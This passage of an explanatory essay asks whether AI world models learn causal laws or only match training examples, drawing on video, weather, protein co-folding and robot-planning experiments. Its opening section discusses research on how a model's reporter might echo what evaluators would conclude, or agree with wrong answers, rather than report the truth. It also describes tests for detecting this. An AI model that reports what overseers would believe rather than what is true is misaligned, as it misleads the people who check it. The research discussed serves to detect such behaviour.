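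The rewards make this easier than it sounds. If s averages 1, a model that can't observe s earns as much on average by agreeing with wrong answers as by correcting them. A model that can observe s earns more by correcting whenever s is below 1, so training had already rewarded the desired behaviour for the better evaluators. The test only required the model to continue in the same direction. The reward also required knowing the correct sum.

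In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for an unbiased article. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, was even-handed in 82.0%. Labels therefore prevented only part of the bias from the slanted articles.

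Neither experiment had an evaluator who knew less than the model. For the vault, developers would have to describe an evaluator who can't be fooled by any camera, and the training data couldn't include that evaluator's verdicts in the hard cases. The model might report what is really in the room, or it might equally report what people imagine such an evaluator would say.

### What a successful method would have to show

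Success would require showing that a system represents the truth and the record separately. At the weather station, an experimenter could test this by editing activations during a windy hour when the gauge is jammed. Editing the representation of the gauge from "jammed" to "working" should change the predicted reading from "no wind" to "wind" without changing the represented wind. Editing the represented wind to calm, with the gauge still jammed, should leave the predicted reading at "no wind" but lower the predicted chance of moving trees from 0.9 to 0.1. A representation of what someone watching the gauge would conclude would fail this test, because it would change whenever the reading did.

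One prize-winning proposal to the Alignment Research Center used a similar idea in training. It would change the predictor's internal state until the reporter answered one question differently, rerun the predictor, and see how the reporter's other answers changed. Such tests don't need a label for the particular case, so they are one of the few kinds of evidence that can extend to cases humans can't judge, provided that people understand how the scene and the sensor are related well enough to predict the effect of each edit.

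The separation would also have to hold in cases that no one could label when the system gave its answer. Researchers can test some of these cases by recording the answer and checking it when a better instrument becomes available. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had knowingly seen it. In 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope, about one degree from the predicted place. Researchers could check an AI system's answers about hidden quantities in the same way, as long as neither the training data nor the evaluators had access to the later observation. Passing would be strong evidence against an evaluation simulator if the evaluators of the time would have answered differently. Developers would have to assume that the system answers questions no instrument will ever settle as it answers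 the ones researchers can check. The impossibility theorem shows why good behaviour elsewhere cannot prove this.

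## Video, weather and molecular models outside their training range

The laws of physics let researchers check a system's answers even in conditions absent from its training data. A ball with no force acting on it keeps its speed, even if the training data included no ball moving that slowly. Experimenters can therefore withhold some conditions from training, or alter them afterwards, and work out what a system that had learned the law would predict. A system that matches each new case to similar old ones will often predict something else.

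### Balls outside the range of speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators on simple animations of a ball crossing the screen at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. The generators received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and had to produce the rest.

On the constant-speed task, a network with 310 million weights trained on 3 million videos had an average velocity error of 0.012 inside the training range, close to the measuring software's own error of 0.010 on the true videos. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the network's error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A smaller network's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

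When the balls in the training videos were all either very slow or very fast, and a test ball started at a speed in between, the generators tended to speed it up or slow it down until it moved like the balls in one of the two groups. They got most of these cases right once the researchers narrowed the speed gap between the groups.

In another test, the training balls all moved right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, and the generators made slower balls move too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, a slow ball moving right would occasionally turn round. Kang and colleagues attribute this to matching with the closest training video. A ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so their explanation makes more sense if the network compares pixels. A slow ball hardly moves in three frames, so its direction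 is hard to see. Either way, a network that had learned that balls keep their velocity would not have turned the ball round.

The generators also failed to keep shapes constant. After training on red balls and blue squares, they turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares immediately after the three given frames, in all 1,400 test cases. The training videos fit the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that red objects are balls equally well, and the network's inductive bias favoured the second.

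Video models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as bars and jars, which fell and hit one another. They held back ten of the 70 possible sets of four and asked people whether the generated videos of those sets looked physically wrong. When a model had trained on six sets, which together included every pair of kinds, people judged 67% of the videos to be wrong. This fell to 18% with 30 sets and 10% with 60. Each set had 100,000 videos in every condition, so the improvement came from a greater variety of sets, not more examples of each one.

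### Judging realistic video

Such tests are harder to run on commercial video generators because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) describes videos of a basketball bouncing downstairs, generated by Google's Veo 3, as respecting gravity and conserving momentum. But videos of bouncing balls are very common, so a generator could produce a good one either by learning physical laws or by imitating similar videos.

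Benchmarks that score realism have the same limitation. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five physical laws it obeys, including that liquids flow naturally, solid objects don't pass through each other and nothing floats. Its version of Newton's first law is that objects don't move without external forces, which Kang and colleagues' gliding balls would violate. A low score is evidence that a model hasn't learned a law, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has, unless the scene is known to differ from the training videos.

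Text prompts also make it harder to tell what a video model has learned. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video might fall because the model represents the scene's dynamics, or only because the prompt said that it falls.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but "do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints". This standard is demanding, because a network could learn a law to a good approximation without enforcing it. A more useful question in the survey is whether a system can learn physical laws from video alone or also has to act.

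### Disturbing a learned atmosphere

AI weather models offer a better test because their training data is public and meteorologists know how the atmosphere responds to many disturbances. These models take a map of the atmosphere's current state, predict the state some hours later, and repeat the process to forecast further ahead. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

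Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, disturbed the atmosphere of Pangu-Weather, one of the early successful models. They started from the average weather for a season, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network would have changed this average state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

x(t+1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

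where N is the network, x̄ is the average state and f is an optional push from outside, such as extra heat. With no disturbance and no push, the state stays at x̄ forever. Anything that happens after a disturbance is therefore the network's response to it.

Hakim and Masanam found that local disturbances spread outwards from their source at realistic speeds. They had expected a disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it. Steady weak heating over the tropics produced the expected pattern of winds nearby and a train of waves that reached higher latitudes over the following weeks.

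In their hardest test, they put an area of low pressure in the middle of the atmosphere and left the air around it undisturbed. On a rotating planet, air first flows towards the low and then turns until it circles the low. The network's predicted winds pointed inwards after one hour, had turned clockwise after three, and ran nearly parallel to the pressure pattern after six. The winds turned more slowly at the equator, as expected.

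They also placed weak low-pressure systems in the tropical Atlantic. Systems less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below the surrounding pressure did not develop, while stronger ones grew into hurricanes. When the researchers removed all the water vapour from the air, a storm that had intensified rapidly now decayed. This is physically correct, because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water.

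The dry-air result is weaker evidence than it looks. Hurricanes don't form in dry air, so a network that had stored only this association would give the same answer. The wind test is harder to explain as matching to training examples, because the training data outside the tropics contain nothing very similar to a deep low without its usual winds. But Hakim and Masanam compared the responses with textbook descriptions and did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the agreement is qualitative.

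### Training without the strongest storms

None of those disturbances required the network to predict a storm stronger than any it had seen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet, another early AI weather model, could do this. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the historical record. To create artificial ones, they removed from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. In total, it removed a quarter of the data.

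For comparison, they trained some networks on all the data and others on a set that was just as small but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks of each kind and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In this data, Category 5 means a central pressure below 970 hPa.

The networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The smaller training set made no difference. The networks trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening on the first day, but it slowed dramatically near 988 hPa, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When given a starting storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. The balls in the generated videos similarly drifted back towards speeds in the training data.

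A physical law connects the pressure pattern in such a storm to its winds:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. ERA5's storms obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts did not, even from networks that had trained on all the data and predicted the storms' strength well. A good forecast of intensity therefore did not require the network to respect the balance. Sun and colleagues doubt that enforcing it would solve the problem, since the networks without strong storms broke it no more badly than the others.

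### Excellent forecasts all the same

In September, Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks that season more accurately than any other public model or the US National Hurricane Center. Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida, in October. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, conventional models had first predicted that it would move towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's had predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

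Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared recent AI models with the leading European physics-based system. DeepMind's FGN model gave better location probabilities for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. Its advantage was larger around cyclones than across the world's weather as a whole, which would be unexpected if it worked well only on ordinary days.

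These successes are compatible with the withheld-storm results. A storm's track depends mostly on the large-scale winds that carry it, and those winds are not rare. Sun and colleagues' networks trained without strong storms predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the other networks did, and failed only to predict their strength. The models now in use have also trained on decades of strong storms, so a typical hurricane season lies well within their training range, as does Isaias, which made landfall as a Category 2 storm.

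The remaining weakness barely affects average scores. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. Doubling a model's errors at those points, with its errors elsewhere unchanged, would raise its average error by only about 0.5%. Sun and colleagues found that removing the strong storms from the training data left global accuracy almost unchanged.

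AI weather models do less well on rare events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few typhoons that turned suddenly. An April 2026 study by Zhongwei Zhang and co-workers, which Chalumeau and colleagues cite, found that physics-based models also did better on record-breaking extremes.

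Even the best AI models in Chalumeau and colleagues' comparison underestimated the strongest winds. Part of the cause may be their training data, ERA5, which itself understates the peak winds of cyclones. The models' storms were similar in strength to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger winds. If this is not a coincidence, the models learned ERA5's error along with the weather.

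The same models kept a realistic relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's peak wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. FGN's training scored each quantity at each place separately, so it did not directly reward getting this relation right. The result is encouraging, but this test is much easier than the balance equation because it requires only that stronger winds go with lower pressure, not that either value is correct.

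### Proteins with altered binding sites

Most drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 places the molecule correctly about 80% of the time on a standard benchmark, but that there are persistent concerns about overlap with the training data.

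Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the pocket to see whether the molecule would leave. Their main example was a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged parts of the pocket hold ATP's negatively charged tail in place. The researchers replaced all 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways: with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and would fill the pocket; or with amino acids of roughly opposite size and polarity.

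The researchers tested four models. With glycine, all four left ATP in much the same place. With the bulkier replacements, some models moved it but still tended to place it in the original pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The researchers then repeated the alterations on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3 alone. Among its confident predictions, the share within two ångströms of the molecule's original position fell from 78% to between 42% and 52%, so the model responded to the changes, but far too little.

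Masters and colleagues checked their expectations with physics-based simulations, and the results weaken the glycine test. The simulated ATP stayed in the original pocket 61% of the time and in the glycine version 42% of the time, so predicting that it would stay in the glycine version was not much of a mistake. It never stayed in the other two versions, so the predictions that it would were clear failures.

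The researchers also attached small chemical groups to a glucose molecule until it could no longer bind. One model, Chai-1, moved the glucose out of the binding pocket after the first addition, which the paper describes as the expected response. But in the simulation, the glucose was still bound 81% of the time after the first addition, and 6% of the time after the second. Chai-1 may have been reacting to an unfamiliar molecule instead of calculating the forces on it. When the researchers gave ATP's tail a positive charge, which the pocket should repel, two models partly moved it out by the final step and the other two barely changed their predictions.

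Masters and colleagues offer an explanation that concerns the models' input more than physics. Most co-folding models look up related proteins and known structures. If only a few amino acids change, the search probably returns the same relatives, so much of the input stays the same. Selection in the data may also contribute, because the models learn from structures that researchers managed to determine, and there is no structure of a protein bound to a molecule that doesn't bind to it.

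*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, a later benchmark, supports the claim that these models match new cases to training examples. Accuracy correlated strongly with similarity to the training data under every definition of success used. When a prediction was wrong, the model had either never generated the ligand's correct position or had generated it but ranked another one higher.

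Predicted structures can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes earlier searches for new drug-like molecules in which structures from AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, led to about as many good candidates as experimental structures did. However, the co-folding models did badly on the kind of question a chemist would ask about the effects of a mutation that changes the pocket.

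### Futures that depend on the action

A robot has to predict what each possible action would do, and predictions that look right can be useless for this. Suppose a robot arm reaches behind a screen to push a hidden block. The camera shows the same picture whether the arm touches the block or misses it, although only touching it will bring the block within reach later. Training a network to predict images therefore does little to make it distinguish the two cases.

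In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call this failure "counterfactual collapse". They measured it in simulated tasks by comparing the network's internal predictions for different series of actions from the same starting point. Their score is the chance that the predictions for two series with different outcomes are further apart than those for two series with the same outcome, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

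| Network | Hidden block: score | Hidden block: success | Maze: score | Maze: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained mainly to reconstruct images | 0.61 | 47.8% | 0.58 | 52.4% |
| Best standard method | 0.71 | 65.1% | 0.70 | 67.3% |
| Trained to separate outcomes | 0.84 | 74.6% | 0.86 | 78.9% |

In the maze, different corridors looked almost identical, so a turn could take the robot to the wrong place without changing what it saw. The network trained to reconstruct images did poorly on both tasks. Zhou and Zhang's method separates futures that look alike but have different outcomes. When they left these pairs out of training, the success rate fell to 67.5% with the block and 69.1% in the maze.

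In a third task, a series of kitchen chores, the planner sometimes failed because it chose actions that its model wrongly predicted would go well. These cases made up 18.4% of failures with the best standard method and 9.7% with the new method.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the new method received the true outcomes from the simulator, such as the hidden block's position, during training. A version that used randomly chosen pairs for contrast succeeded with the block 68.1% of the time. Access to the outcomes therefore probably explains only part of the gain, but Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they have not run the control that would settle this. Their network distinguishes only the futures that matter for its tasks, and they don't claim that it recovers a structural causal model.

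### New combinations, new magnitudes and changed mechanisms

These systems are most accurate on new combinations of familiar elements, provided that training covered enough combinations. They do worse on new magnitudes, especially those outside the training range. Kang and colleagues removed blocks of speeds from the collision videos and found that errors were small when training speeds surrounded the missing block on all sides, and large only beyond the outer edge of the training data. A network can therefore predict cases it has never seen by interpolating between cases it has seen, without having learned the law it would need to extrapolate.

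For the weather models, whether a storm resembled the training data depended on its mechanism as well as its pressure. The training data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help the models predict strong tropical storms, because temperature contrasts drive storms outside the tropics, whereas heat from condensing water drives tropical ones. Networks trained with strong tropical storms from elsewhere, but none from the western Pacific, could still predict some there. For three of 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on everything. The networks therefore transferred what they had learned between places where storms share a mechanism, which goes beyond matching on location and pressure.

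Tests that changed a mechanism gave the most mixed results. Pangu-Weather responded correctly when the air lost its moisture, but the co-folding models often ignored changes to the binding pocket. One plausible reason is that humidity varies a lot in weather data, even between places with similar winds and pressure, so a weather model has to learn its effects. The amino acids in a pocket seldom change while the rest of the protein stays the same, and a co-folding model can usually find the pocket from the rest of the protein. The video generators also relied on the wrong property after training on red balls and blue squares, where colour and shape never varied separately.

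If this explanation is right, the remedy is training data in which the relevant causes vary independently of everything else. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with language models trained to simulate text-based environments. How much these models helped agents depended on how much of the environment the recorded behaviour covered. For co-folding models, the obvious addition is data on molecules that fail to bind, which the later benchmark suggests the pharmaceutical industry already has. More varied data would help less with unprecedented magnitudes, since no archive contains storms stronger than any that has occurred. Sun and colleagues suggest generating such storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data. The weather model's knowledge of storms beyond the record would then come from the equations in those physics-based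 models.
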